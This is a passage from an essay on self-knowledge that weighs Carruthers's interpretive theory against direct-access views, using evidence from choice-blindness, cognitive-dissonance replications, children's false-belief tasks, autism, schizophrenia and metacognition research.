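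Peters thinks this is what happens. The child needs to reason about herself only while she is acquiring the method. People tend to save mental effort, so once the connection is in place, she goes straight from "The shop is shut" to "I believe that the shop is shut". Peters compares the result to Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism. She no longer treats the closed shop as evidence about herself, so her knowledge is not psychologically inferential. He argues that it is not epistemically inferential either, because its justification comes from the reliability of the process, not from another belief. Unlike Byrne, he doesn't think the process always gives the right answer, since a person can judge that something is so without coming to believe it. But he thinks judgement and belief go together often enough for the process to be reliable.

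The second part of this argument relies on externalism, which Peters assumes without defending. His account of the psychology is more interesting and doesn't depend on externalism. If he is right, Carruthers could be correct about how self-knowledge originates but wrong about how adults get it, just as a pianist who learned a piece by reading the notes one at a time may no longer read them when she plays.

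Peters's evidence that people make this transition is weaker. He cites the wide agreement among philosophers that people answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world, but Carruthers can accept this, since he only adds that people then interpret the answer they hear. Peters thinks his account is simpler because it omits this last step. Each self-ascription is simpler on his account, but the account requires a direct connection that Carruthers's doesn't, so simplicity doesn't decide between the two.

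Peters restricts his claim to beliefs that figure in a person's conscious thinking, and allows that people often learn their other beliefs by interpreting themselves. If he is right, someone who has just judged that the shop is shut will usually be correct that she believes it, even if her behaviour suggests otherwise. On Carruthers's account, whatever would mislead an observer about her belief should be able to mislead her too.

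## Experiments in which people misreport their attitudes and reasons

If people know their attitudes by interpreting themselves, misleading evidence should give them false beliefs about what they think. Psychologists have been giving people such evidence in experiments since the 1950s, and the participants often say things about themselves that appear to be false.

The experiments involve different kinds of mistake. Someone may be wrong about why she likes a thing, what she thought of it last week, or what she thinks of it now. A defender of direct self-knowledge can easily accept the first two mistakes, since opinions have causes that people never notice, and people have to rely on memory for their past opinions. Only a mistake about a present attitude bears directly on the asymmetry thesis.

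Even when people seem to misreport a present attitude, their report may be true. Suppose someone persuades Ben to write a glowing reference for a colleague he dislikes, and he says afterwards that he likes her. He may still dislike her and have misread himself, or writing about her good points may have made him like her, in which case his report is true, however he came to know it. To show that Ben misreported his attitude, we need evidence, apart from what he says, that he still dislikes her.

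### Mistakes about causes and about the past

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, researchers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked them why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone said no.

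Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation think of a plausible reason for preferring one pair of stockings to another and report that, rather than looking inward for the cause of their choice. An onlooker would have given the same sort of reason and would also have been wrong.

The shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, but they did think the pair they chose was the best, and they said so. Nisbett and Wilson allow that a person knows what she is attending to and sensing, and that she knows more than observers do about her emotions, evaluations and plans.

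An interpretive theorist might reply that the shoppers also misreported some attitudes. A woman who says she chose a pair because it was softer implies that she judged it softer, and she may have made no such judgement until she was asked to explain her choice. But she may also have made it while choosing. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have a habit of holding off on the first things they see in favour of later ones. If so, the last pair could have felt softer to her because by then she was ready to choose. She would be right about her judgement and ignorant only of its cause.

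George Goethals and Richard Reckman studied how people misremember their past attitudes in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973). They asked high-school students for their opinions on several issues, including the busing of pupils to achieve racial integration. A week or two later they put students who agreed about busing into small groups, each with a confederate who had prepared arguments for the other side. The confederates were very persuasive. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, and warned them that their accuracy would be checked. Students who hadn't been in a discussion remembered their answers well. Those who had favoured busing but been talked out of it recalled, on average, that they had been against it all along.

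The students seem to have inferred their past opinions from their present ones. This mistake gives no reason to doubt that they knew their present opinions, and if anything it depends on their knowing them.

### People who explain their choices accurately

The shoppers could easily have missed the effect of position, since people don't usually decide to prefer things on the right. People report the influences on their choices more accurately when they might have weighed those influences deliberately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of options that differed in nine respects. In two of their studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, which varied in features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, they were real films, and participants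 later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers recruited 300 people for each study and analysed the answers of roughly 240.

Afterwards, each participant said how much weight she had given to each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights by fitting mathematical models to her choices. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of weights for each participant, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films.

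Some of this success was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute and only had to say which one. But when Morris and colleagues left these people out, the average correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Those who had used a particular shortcut, such as considering only one attribute, were about twice as likely to report using it as those who hadn't.

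Morris and colleagues think earlier researchers underestimated people's accuracy because they assumed everyone chooses by a weighted sum of all the attributes. Only about 40 per cent of Morris and colleagues' own participants did so. If a man looks only at the size of a home and says so, a researcher who fits a weighted sum of nine attributes to his choices may wrongly conclude that he doesn't know how he chose.

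These results, like those of the stocking experiment, concern the causes of choices, so they don't directly show that people know their beliefs. They also don't show that people know the causes without inference, since someone who chose the larger home 90 times could notice the pattern. However, Morris and colleagues also found that participants described their choices more accurately than informed observers did. The results do rule out a general claim that people make up their reasons, so someone who thinks confabulation is the normal case can no longer treat the stocking experiment as typical.

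### Defending an answer one didn't give

In studies of "choice blindness", researchers secretly swap what someone has chosen for something else and see whether she notices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues first used photographs of faces, and later applied the technique to opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral principles or current moral issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with each statement, then turned the page over the back of the clipboard, where a patch of glue pulled off a strip of paper carrying some of the statements and exposed opposite statements underneath. When participants turned back, their ratings were still there in their own handwriting, but someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that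 it should be permitted.

The researchers reversed two statements for each participant, then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

During a Swedish general election, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked 162 people about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then altered the answers to put each person in the opposite camp (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent of them accepted the resulting overall political score. Up to 48 per cent were then willing to consider voting for the other coalition, whereas ordinary polls had found at most 10 per cent open to switching.

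Anyone who accepts an altered answer is mistaken about the past, because she thinks she gave an answer she didn't. The mistake is understandable, since her own handwriting on a form is usually excellent evidence of what she wrote. Like Kate with her therapist, she trusted a source that happened to be wrong. Whether she also misreports a *present* attitude depends on what she believes when she defends the reversed statement.

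She may still oppose e-mail monitoring and be wrong about what she believes. She may never have had a settled opinion and may be forming one as she speaks, like the councillor asked about the bypass. Or the arguments that occur to her may change her mind. Some participants may also have noticed something odd and been too polite to say so.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) reports two experiments on whether altering people's stated opinions has lasting effects on their attitudes. In the first, 140 people stated their political opinions and were then shown their answers, some of which had been altered. One group only had to confirm their answers, while the other also had to give reasons for them. Participants corrected about half the alterations. When asked about the same issues later in the session and again a week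 afterwards, both groups had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. The second experiment, with 232 people, produced the same results.

The larger shift suggests that many people had changed their minds. If they had only misremembered their answers, giving reasons for them shouldn't have made so much difference, but people who argue for a view often come to find it convincing. Many of the reports were therefore probably true by the end of the week, though they may not have been true at the start. Someone could misreport her opinion on Monday without realizing it, argue for the view she reported, and hold that view by Tuesday.

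Other studies have also found that people accept altered answers as their own. Strandberg and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American Voters*, had 136 people in New York rate Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on various traits, then moved most of their answers towards the middle. Of these people, 94 per cent accepted the moderate answers as their own. The researchers found much the same online with 498 people. In Argentina, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017), in *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions*, also found that people accepted altered answers, but found no change in how people intended to vote. So the effect on voting intentions is less well established than the failure to notice altered answers.

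Rieznik and colleagues also found that how easily they could alter an answer depended on how confident people were and how strongly they agreed or disagreed. This fits the suggestion that people often accept a reversed answer because they had no firm opinion. People were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. This may be because they had some access to their original opinion, or because people miss alterations mainly on questions they feel unsure about.

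If people have Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism, and a participant believed that e-mail monitoring should be illegal, the mechanism should have been able to supply that belief when the researcher asked what she thought. The belief would then have conflicted with the answer on the form. Carruthers can say that she didn't consult such a mechanism because none exists. But a supporter of the mechanism can say that she had no belief for it to copy, or that she simply read the answer from the form. The results fit an interpretive theory well, but they don't rule out the monitoring mechanism.

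### Arguing against one's own opinion

In "induced-compliance" experiments, researchers get people to say or write something that conflicts with what they think, then ask for their opinion. The best-known example is Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Students spent an hour on a very dull task, and the researchers then paid some of them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. With 20 students in each group, the average ratings of the task on a scale from −5 to +5 were 1.35 for those paid one dollar, −0.05 for those paid twenty, and −0.45 for those who hadn't told the lie.

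Festinger explained this by "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict. Unlike twenty dollars, one dollar wasn't a good excuse for the lie, so the students who received it eased their discomfort by changing their attitude to the task. Self-perception theory has a different explanation. If a man says he enjoyed something and got almost nothing for saying it, an observer would conclude that he probably did enjoy it, and the man concludes the same about himself.

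Later researchers usually varied how much choice people had, rather than the reward. They asked students to write an essay supporting a policy the students opposed, such as higher tuition fees. They reminded some students that they could refuse, and simply told others to write it. Those reminded that they could refuse usually reported a more favourable attitude to the policy afterwards than the others did.

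Carruthers takes this to be a misreport. In *The Opacity of Mind* he suggests that a student who has freely argued for something she considers harmful feels bad about it. When asked about her attitude, she considers the possible answers. Saying that she favours the increase makes her essay seem less bad, which makes her feel better, so she gives that answer. Her mindreading system treats the answer as sincere, and she comes to believe that she favours the increase. If she had direct access to her opposition, she would realise that she was saying something false.

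This explanation works only if her attitude stayed the same until she answered. For evidence that it did, Carruthers relies on experiments in which students could first ease their discomfort another way. Linda Simon and colleagues (1995) let students say the issue was unimportant, and Patrick Gosling and colleagues (2006) let them deny responsibility for the essay. Students who did this before rating their attitude showed little or no shift. If writing the essay had already changed their minds, the order of the questions shouldn't have mattered.

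That argument is ingenious, but it doesn't quite show that the answer was false. The order of the questions helps to establish when the student's attitude changed, but it doesn't rule out a change. Even if her attitude hadn't changed while she was writing, it may have changed when she answered. She considered the question and decided she was in favour, and she could have acquired the attitude by making that decision.

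In *On the Propositional Nature of Cognitive Consistency*, Bertram Gawronski and Fritz Strack (2004) asked students for their opinion on a topic and also measured how quickly they associated it with good or bad things. Writing the essay under free choice changed the students' stated opinions but not their associations. Carruthers would expect this result if the old attitude had survived, but we would also expect it if the students had changed their beliefs but not their gut reactions.

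Another problem is that these experiments were small. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, list 104 earlier essay-writing experiments, with a median of 13.5 people per condition. The six they list from Simon's and Gosling's papers had 33 to 64 participants each, divided into three or four groups. They calculate that a study would need 86 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. Only one of the 104 came close, with 70 per group. None was preregistered, meaning that no one had publicly committed to an analysis in advance.

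### The 39-laboratory replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 study by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had found a very large effect with 10 people in each group. They excluded some students, including those who had guessed the purpose, and analysed the answers of the remaining 3,822.

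In most laboratories, students rated their agreement with a rise in tuition fees from 1 to 9 at least a week before the main session. At that session they learned that a university committee already had enough arguments against an increase and now wanted arguments in favour. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. The experimenter told one group to begin. He reminded a second group that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and gave them a form to sign. A third group, who also had a free choice, suggested other topics for the committee to look into. Everyone then rated their agreement with the increase again and, later, how free they had felt to refuse.

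| Group | Agreement before | Agreement after | Average change | Felt free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse, argued for the increase | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 6.50 |
| Told to write, argued for the increase | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 4.44 |
| Free to refuse, wrote about other topics | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 6.91 |

(Some students had no earlier rating, so the average change doesn't always equal the difference between the two averages.)

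Students who felt free to refuse were no more favourable afterwards than those who had received instructions. But the students who argued for the increase ended up about half a point more favourable than those who wrote about something else. Vaidis and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded students who hadn't followed the instructions, and when they used four questions about attitude instead of one. They also found no significant variation between laboratories.

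The missing effect of choice counts against both interpretive explanations. If self-perception theory is right, an essay that someone chose to write should be better evidence of her attitude than one she was told to write. If Carruthers is right, she should feel worse about the essay she chose, and so have more reason to give the comforting answer. But the students who had a choice felt no more uncomfortable or conflicted than those who didn't.

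An interpretive theorist might point out that observers make too little allowance for instructions. Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed this in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), where people read essays about Fidel Castro and guessed the writers' opinions. They thought that pro-Castro writers were more favourable to him than anti-Castro writers, even when they knew that the side had been assigned. But they did make some allowance for the assignment. On a scale from 10 to 70, they put the pro-Castro writer at about 60 if she had chosen her side and about 44 if she hadn't. If the students had interpreted themselves in the same way, we would expect the effect to be at least a little weaker when they were told to write.

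A better defence is that even the students with a choice didn't choose which side to argue. They only agreed to help a committee that had asked for arguments in favour. A sensible observer would learn almost nothing about a student's opinion from this, whichever group she was in. Perhaps, then, neither group used the essay as evidence about themselves. That would reconcile the result with the interpretive theory, but the theory would then have nothing to explain, and the experiment would no longer support it.

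The remaining half-point difference is between students who argued for the increase and students who wrote about something else. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that it may come from inconsistency between what students thought and what they wrote, or from self-persuasion, in which people find reasons for a view and are persuaded by them. They think self-perception is a poor explanation because the students who argued for the increase reported more discomfort and conflict, which self-perception theory doesn't involve.

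This objection to self-perception is weaker than it sounds, because students could have felt uncomfortable about their essays and also inferred their attitudes from them. There is also little sign that the discomfort produced the change. When Vaidis and colleagues took discomfort into account, the difference between the groups grew slightly, and among students who had a choice, those who felt worse were less favourable to the increase. But self-persuasion explains the difference more simply than either discomfort or self-interpretation. A student who has spent five minutes listing what the university could do with more money may really mind the increase a little less, in which case her report is true but gives us no evidence about how she knows her attitude.

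The students began very close to the bottom of the scale, and after arguing for higher fees they were still firmly against them. Students who wrote about other topics also moved up by about half a point, so some of the rise did not come from arguing for higher fees. Even if the remaining difference were entirely misreporting, the average student would have been slightly wrong about how strongly she opposed the increase, but still right that she opposed it.

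### Whether the students had too much choice

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that the replication failed because the students who received instructions still felt fairly free. They rated their freedom at 4.44 on average, close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. If they felt free enough to experience dissonance, they would have changed their attitudes too, and the two groups would look alike.

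Sleegers and colleagues agree that the rating was relatively high. But they found nine earlier studies in which it was higher, and researchers had interpreted all nine as supporting dissonance theory. They add that nobody has established how much freedom is needed. Some theorists think attitudes change more the freer people feel, while others think there is a threshold.

The criticism works only on the second view, that attitudes change once the sense of freedom crosses a threshold. Reminding students that they could refuse raised their sense of freedom by about two points. If attitudes changed gradually with that sense, a sample this large should have shown at least a small difference between the groups' attitudes. The threshold view can explain why it didn't, but only if the threshold is low enough that most students in both groups had crossed it.

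Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, examined how free each student reported feeling, regardless of group. Among students who argued for the increase, attitudes moved towards the essay's position only in those who reported feeling very free. Pauer and colleagues take this to be consistent with the original theory, and it would also fit the interpretive reading.

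Sleegers and colleagues reply that this is a correlation nobody had planned to test, and that something else may explain it. Students who were strongly against the increase may have felt less free when arguing for it and also been less likely to change their minds. The theory also doesn't explain why, among students who wrote about other topics, those who felt freer became less favourable. Another possible explanation is that students rated their freedom after rating the increase, so those who had become more favourable to it may have looked back on the essay as something they had been happy to write.

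This reply seems right, since the researchers controlled what the experimenter said but not how free a student felt. The weak manipulation is a reason not to conclude that choice never matters, but it doesn't justify continuing to treat the older experiments as good evidence that people misread themselves.

### Nodding and shaking

Nodding would be a particularly good clue for an interpreter, and researchers can get people to nod without making them wonder why. In *The Effects of Overt Head Movements on Persuasion*, Gary Wells and Richard Petty (1980) told students that they were testing headphones. Some had to nod while listening, some had to shake their heads, and others kept still. Between pieces of music, they heard an editorial in favour of raising tuition from $587 to $750. Afterwards, the students who had nodded said on average that tuition should be $646, compared with $582 for those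 who had kept still and $467 for those who had shaken their heads.

In *Overt Head Movements and Persuasion*, Pablo Briñol and Petty (2003) found that nodding doesn't always increase agreement. People who nodded were more persuaded by strong arguments than people who shook their heads, but less persuaded by weak ones. If the students had simply inferred that they agreed from the fact that they were nodding, nodding should increase agreement however weak the arguments are. Briñol and Petty think that nodding makes people more confident in whatever they are thinking. Someone listening to a bad argument is thinking how bad it is, and nodding makes her surer of that.

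Carruthers can accept this, since on his view people interpret their own nodding as a sign that they endorse their thoughts, just as they would interpret someone else's. But the participants' confidence in their thoughts may really have risen. If nodding made a participant surer that the argument was bad, she became more opposed to the proposal and reported this correctly. So the experiment may show that people's movements affect their attitudes without showing that people misread them.

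A supporter of Carruthers could say that the woman became more confident through self-interpretation, because she noticed the nodding and took it as a sign of confidence. That may be true, but then self-interpretation helped to form her attitude. It doesn't follow that she needed to interpret herself again to know she had it.

Petty, Briñol and others have since studied related effects of posture and gesture. The head-movement experiments appear to have had no large, preregistered replication, and it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from them, given what happened when 39 laboratories repeated a much better established experiment.

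### Whether people could have direct access at other times

Even if some of these people did misreport their present attitudes, Nichols and Stich, who accept both methods, can still say that people interpret themselves only when they don't or can't use the direct method. Experimenters who set out to mislead people about themselves will sometimes succeed, but this doesn't show that people never know their attitudes directly, just as optical illusions don't show that people never see what is in front of them.

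Carruthers objects that people can't tell when they are confabulating. The shopper who talks about softness feels no different from someone giving her real reason. If she had a direct method as well as inference, it would be strange that she never notices switching between them. This is a fair point against anyone who relies on how self-knowledge feels, but it is less effective against Nichols and Stich, whose mechanism works outside awareness. Similarly, someone who can recognise a friend by his face or by his walk may not know which she used.

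The two-method view needs to specify when the direct method fails, because otherwise its supporters could explain away any mistake. The experiments suggest that it fails when people are asked about something other than a present belief, such as the cause of a choice, an opinion they have given up (like the students' earlier views on busing), or one they have yet to form. A mechanism that copies present beliefs can't supply these, and people have made their clearest mistakes about them. On this view, mistakes should be rare when someone asks a person directly for a firm opinion that nothing has happened to change.

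Carruthers would also expect few mistakes there, since he thinks people usually interpret their own inner speech correctly. To separate the two views, researchers would have to mislead someone about a firm belief and show, by something other than her own report, that she still held it. Most of the essay experiments didn't show this, because they measured only what students said. Students who strongly opposed higher fees gave a different answer after writing the essay, but in the largest experiment they still said they were against the increase.

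## Whether one capacity serves for one's own mind and for others'

It is difficult to mislead people about a firm belief, but researchers can test the interpretive theory another way, by comparing how well people report their own beliefs with how well they report other people's. If people use the same mindreading capacity for both, children should acquire the two abilities together, and whatever damages one should damage the other. If people have a separate mechanism for monitoring their own beliefs, some people should have one ability without the other.

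How closely the abilities should match depends on what information the shared capacity receives, and Nichols and Stich complain that its supporters rarely specify this. In the version they call "crazy", a person can use only information about her behaviour and surroundings, along with her memory. They reject it because someone who is sitting still can tell you what she is thinking about, or how she just solved a problem in her head. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that people also vaguely detect some of their own mental activity, which she calls "the Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich can't see how anyone could learn from a buzz that she wants to spend next Christmas in Paris. In a third version, the capacity receives information from the mental states themselves. Anna might then find her own beliefs much easier to report than Ben's, even though she uses the same capacity for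 both.

If people are somewhat better at one task than the other, this doesn't show that they have two capacities. It would be much stronger evidence if someone had lost the ability to understand other people's beliefs but could still report her own.

Carruthers compares four accounts. The capacities for knowing one's own mind and for knowing others' may be independent, which is roughly what Nichols and Stich think. There may be a single capacity with two modes of access, one of them direct. People may know their own minds first and use that knowledge to understand others. Or, as Carruthers believes, mindreading comes first and people turn it on themselves. His is the only account on which people have no direct access to their own attitudes.

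### What children say they thought

Much of the developmental evidence comes from a simple task that Gopnik and Janet Astington used in a well-known 1988 study. An experimenter shows a child a closed crayon box and asks what is inside. The child says "crayons". The experimenter opens the box, shows the child that it contains birthday candles, and closes it. She then asks what a friend who has never seen the box will think is in it, and what the child thought was in it before it was opened. Many three-year-olds answer "candles" to both questions, although they said "crayons" a minute earlier.

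Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, used young children's mistakes about their own minds to argue against the asymmetry thesis. Many three-year-olds consistently misreport some of the mental states they have just been in, and they have similar trouble with other people's. At about four, children begin to understand that people represent the world and can represent it wrongly, and they get better at reporting their own states and other people's. Gopnik concludes that people use the same theory of the mind to understand themselves and others, and that their knowledge of their own minds only seems direct to them.

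Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled the results of 178 studies of how children understand false beliefs. They compared 117 groups of children who had answered about themselves with 118 groups who had answered about someone else in a similar task, and found no significant difference. Among the youngest children, the two sets of results were almost identical. This counts against the view that children know their own minds first and use that knowledge to understand others.

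But the comparison also suggested that the difference between the questions might change with age, and Sobel (2023) investigated this with more data in *Growing out of your own mind*. Three-year-olds did slightly better on the question about themselves, and older children did slightly better on the question about someone else. The pattern appeared in 91 papers and datasets, in the 37 of them that asked the same children both questions, and in his own laboratory's records of 1,231 children. His laboratory had always asked about the other person first, so the children might have changed their answer the second time. However, he found the same pattern in earlier studies that used the opposite order.

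The effect is very small, accounting for about one per cent of the variation between groups in the largest set of papers. Sobel calculates that even an experiment with 200 children of each age would miss it more often than not. He thinks the effect is a problem for two views. One is that children simply have privileged access to their own minds, which wouldn't explain why older children do better with other people's. The other is that one theory of mind makes questions about oneself and about others equally hard. But a single capacity could produce a small difference if the child has different information about herself and her friend, so the result doesn't require two capacities.

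A group's average scores on the two questions can rise together even if individual children's scores don't. In Sobel's records, about a third of the children got one question right and the other wrong. Some may have been guessing, since the experimenter encouraged children who said they didn't know to guess. Among children of the same age, those who answered correctly about themselves were more likely to answer correctly about the other person. This suggests that the two questions require some of the same abilities, though language skill might explain part of the connection.

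### Whether the children have only forgotten

By the time the child answers, she no longer believes there are crayons in the box. The question about herself is therefore about a past belief, whereas the asymmetry thesis is mainly about present ones. Paul Harris has argued that three-year-olds answer wrongly because they have to remember a belief that conflicts with what they now know, and Wellman and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out. Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, also analyse the task as requiring children to recall their own past beliefs.

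Some of the evidence supports this. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how much they knew beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Sobel cites work by Daniel Bernstein and colleagues in which preschool children with more hindsight bias did worse on sets of false-belief questions that included questions about themselves. They did not do significantly better or worse on a set that asked only about other people. Three-year-olds also have trouble recalling desires they have since given up, although children begin to understand other people's desires at around two. A child may therefore understand what a desire is and still fail to remember one she has given up.

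Gopnik could reply that the child said "crayons" only a minute ago. It would be odd if she had forgotten this, so perhaps she remembers saying it but doesn't understand that she could have believed something false. When asked what she thought, she says what was really there. This plausibly explains the mistake, but it doesn't help to show that self-knowledge is inferential. A child without the concept of a false belief can't ascribe one to herself, however directly and accurately she detects her own beliefs.

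Nichols and Stich can also resist Gopnik's argument by distinguishing *detecting* a person's current mental states from *reasoning* about them, which includes working out what she thought in the past or will do next. Their monitoring mechanism only detects. A child who has to reason about what she used to think may use the same capacity she uses to reason about her friend's thoughts, in which case her mistakes are not evidence of how she knows what she thinks now. Older children's correct answers are not evidence of this either, because a four-year-old can look at the picture on the lid and infer that she must have expected crayons, just as she infers what her friend will expect.

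Asking children about their present states would be a better test, and some evidence suggests that they recognize their own before other people's. Harris and two colleagues found that two- and three-year-olds were more likely to say "I don't know" than "You don't know", and more likely to ask whether someone else knew something than whether they themselves did. Sobel takes this as a sign that children have some early access to their own knowledge and ignorance. But small children spend much of the day answering adults' questions, and "I don't know" is a useful way to get out of answering. A child could learn to say it whenever no answer comes to mind, before she has any idea that knowing is a state people can be in.

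### Autism and schizophrenia

Autistic people tend to find tests of mindreading harder than other people do. If people use the same capacity to understand their own minds, we would expect autistic people to have trouble recognising their own mental states too. Uta Frith and Francesca Happé, whom Nichols and Stich quote, drew this conclusion, suggesting that autistic people have thoughts and feelings but may be unable to recognise them as such, and so may know no more about their own minds than about anyone else's.

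Researchers have mostly tested this by studying how well people judge their own performance. In *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave autistic and non-autistic participants an explicit task, in which they had to say how sure they were, and an implicit task, in which they could show it without words. The autistic participants did worse on the explicit task but not on the implicit one. People who did well on the explicit task also tended to do well on tests of mindreading, but the study found no such connection for the implicit task. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (2020), they found the same contrast between the two tasks with autistic children and adolescents.

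The results for adults are less clear. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, had people bet on whether their answers were correct. Someone who knows when she is likely to be right will bet more on her correct answers than on her mistakes. In a sample of students and another of the general population, people with more autistic traits tended to bet less accurately. But adults with a diagnosis of autism bet as accurately as others of the same age and IQ, although they took longer. They may have used a slower method to work out what other people see at once, or they may have had no difficulty knowing their own minds and simply been more careful.

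Even if autistic people have difficulty with both kinds of task, that may not favour Carruthers. In *Metacognition may be more impaired than mindreading in autism*, Williams, Lind and Happé (2009) agree with him that the two abilities depend on one mechanism, but they think the evidence better supports a mechanism with two modes of access. On Carruthers's theory, it would be surprising if people were worse at reading their own minds than other people's, since they can use their own inner speech and feelings as well as their behaviour. Autistic people might show this pattern because autism also affects a special route to one's own mind, or because they have put more effort into learning about others, who notice their mistakes.

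Schizophrenia may be the opposite case, in which someone understands other people but can no longer keep track of her own thoughts. Some people with schizophrenia report that somebody else is putting thoughts into their heads or controlling their movements. Nichols and Stich suggest that in some of these people the monitoring mechanism is damaged while mindreading is intact. If that is right, and if some autistic people have poor mindreading but can monitor their own thoughts normally, each ability can fail without the other.

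The symptoms don't fit the suggestion very well, though. A woman who complains that her neighbour has put the thought "the shop is on fire" into her head knows which thought she is having but is mistaken about where it came from. If the mechanism that detects her thoughts had broken down, we would expect her to be unable to say what she was thinking, or to get it wrong. Many people with schizophrenia also do badly on tests of mindreading, so it is hard to show that this capacity is intact in the patients who have these symptoms. An interpretive theorist can say that the woman's thoughts feel strange to her and that she is interpreting this odd evidence in the ordinary way.

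### Judging oneself while reading someone else

If two activities depend on the same limited capacity, people should do worse when they attempt both at once. Nicholson and colleagues tested this with non-autistic adults. Some did just the explicit and implicit tasks, and others did them at the same time as a second task that required mindreading. The second task made people's explicit judgements of their own performance less accurate but didn't affect the implicit task.

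Any distraction might have had this effect, so the researchers ran another experiment with more second tasks. *The future of metacognition research* (2024), a review of the field, reports that a comparably demanding task that did not involve mindreading did not make confidence ratings less accurate. This is the best experimental evidence that people use some of the same resources to understand their own minds and other people's.

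Two tasks are still difficult to match for everything but mindreading, because small differences in difficulty can affect how sure people feel. Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka (2026), in *Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, studied tasks that involve response conflict, such as naming the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. Conflict slightly lowered people's confidence in their answers, although they didn't have to think about anyone's mind. Someone can be less confident overall and still be good at telling her correct answers from her mistakes, so this finding doesn't explain away the earlier result. But it does mean that one control experiment is not enough, and that other laboratories should repeat it with different tasks.

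A more recent experiment, reported in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias* (2025), looked for a shared capacity by passing a weak electrical current through an area at the front of the brain. The current changed people's metacognitive bias, which is their general tendency to be more or less confident, but not their performance on a test of mindreading. The researchers conclude that their results provide no evidence that people judge their own performance by turning mindreading on themselves. They warn that the mindreading test may not have been sensitive enough to show an effect, and that more social judgements might have given a different result, since participants judged only their own perceptual decisions.

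### Confidence without a concept of belief

Nearly all of these studies assume that people are thinking about their own minds when they judge how likely they are to be right, but they may not be. Suppose Anna has to say which of two patches of light was brighter. She chooses the left one and rates her confidence at 70 per cent. She could mean that she holds a belief about the patches fairly firmly. But she could equally well mean that the left patch was probably brighter, just as a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain is talking about the weather. To give a rating of the second kind, she has to be sensitive to how good her evidence is, but she doesn't need to know that she has any beliefs.

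A person's brain may signal her mistakes automatically. In *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks* (2025), researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people making visual decisions, and trained a computer program to distinguish the activity that followed mistakes from the activity that followed correct answers. The program could also detect mistakes in recordings from a task in which people compared the pitch of sounds, and it could predict how confident people said they were. So even a stated confidence rating may depend partly on a signal that occurs whether or not the person is thinking about her own mind.

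The same issue arises with animals. A monkey might have to decide which of two patterns is denser, with a large reward for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and a small reward for pressing a third button to skip the question. If it skips mainly the hard questions, it may know that it is uncertain, or it may only have learned that the small reward is the better choice when the patterns look alike or when it feels torn between two responses. The second explanation requires the monkey to be uncertain, but not to think that it is uncertain. Nicholson and colleagues similarly think that the implicit tasks researchers often use with animals test only ordinary decisions about the world.

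They think that explicit ratings, by contrast, do draw on mindreading. The effect of the second task supports this, as does the fact that children begin to give sensible confidence ratings at four or five, about when they begin to pass tests of mindreading. But an explicit rating also has to be put into words or numbers that somebody else will understand. Anna has to decide what "fairly sure" means and what the experimenter will take it to mean, and this might require mindreading even if her sense of how likely she is to be right does not. We can't tell from the experiment whether the second task disturbed that sense or her ability to report it.

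People can also judge how confident somebody else is. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), participants watched another agent make visual decisions and estimated its confidence. They gave higher estimates when the decision was easy, when the agent answered quickly and when it was correct (about 55 on average, compared with 45 after mistakes). Easier decisions raised their estimates when the agent was right but not when it was wrong, and people's confidence in their own answers shows a similar pattern.

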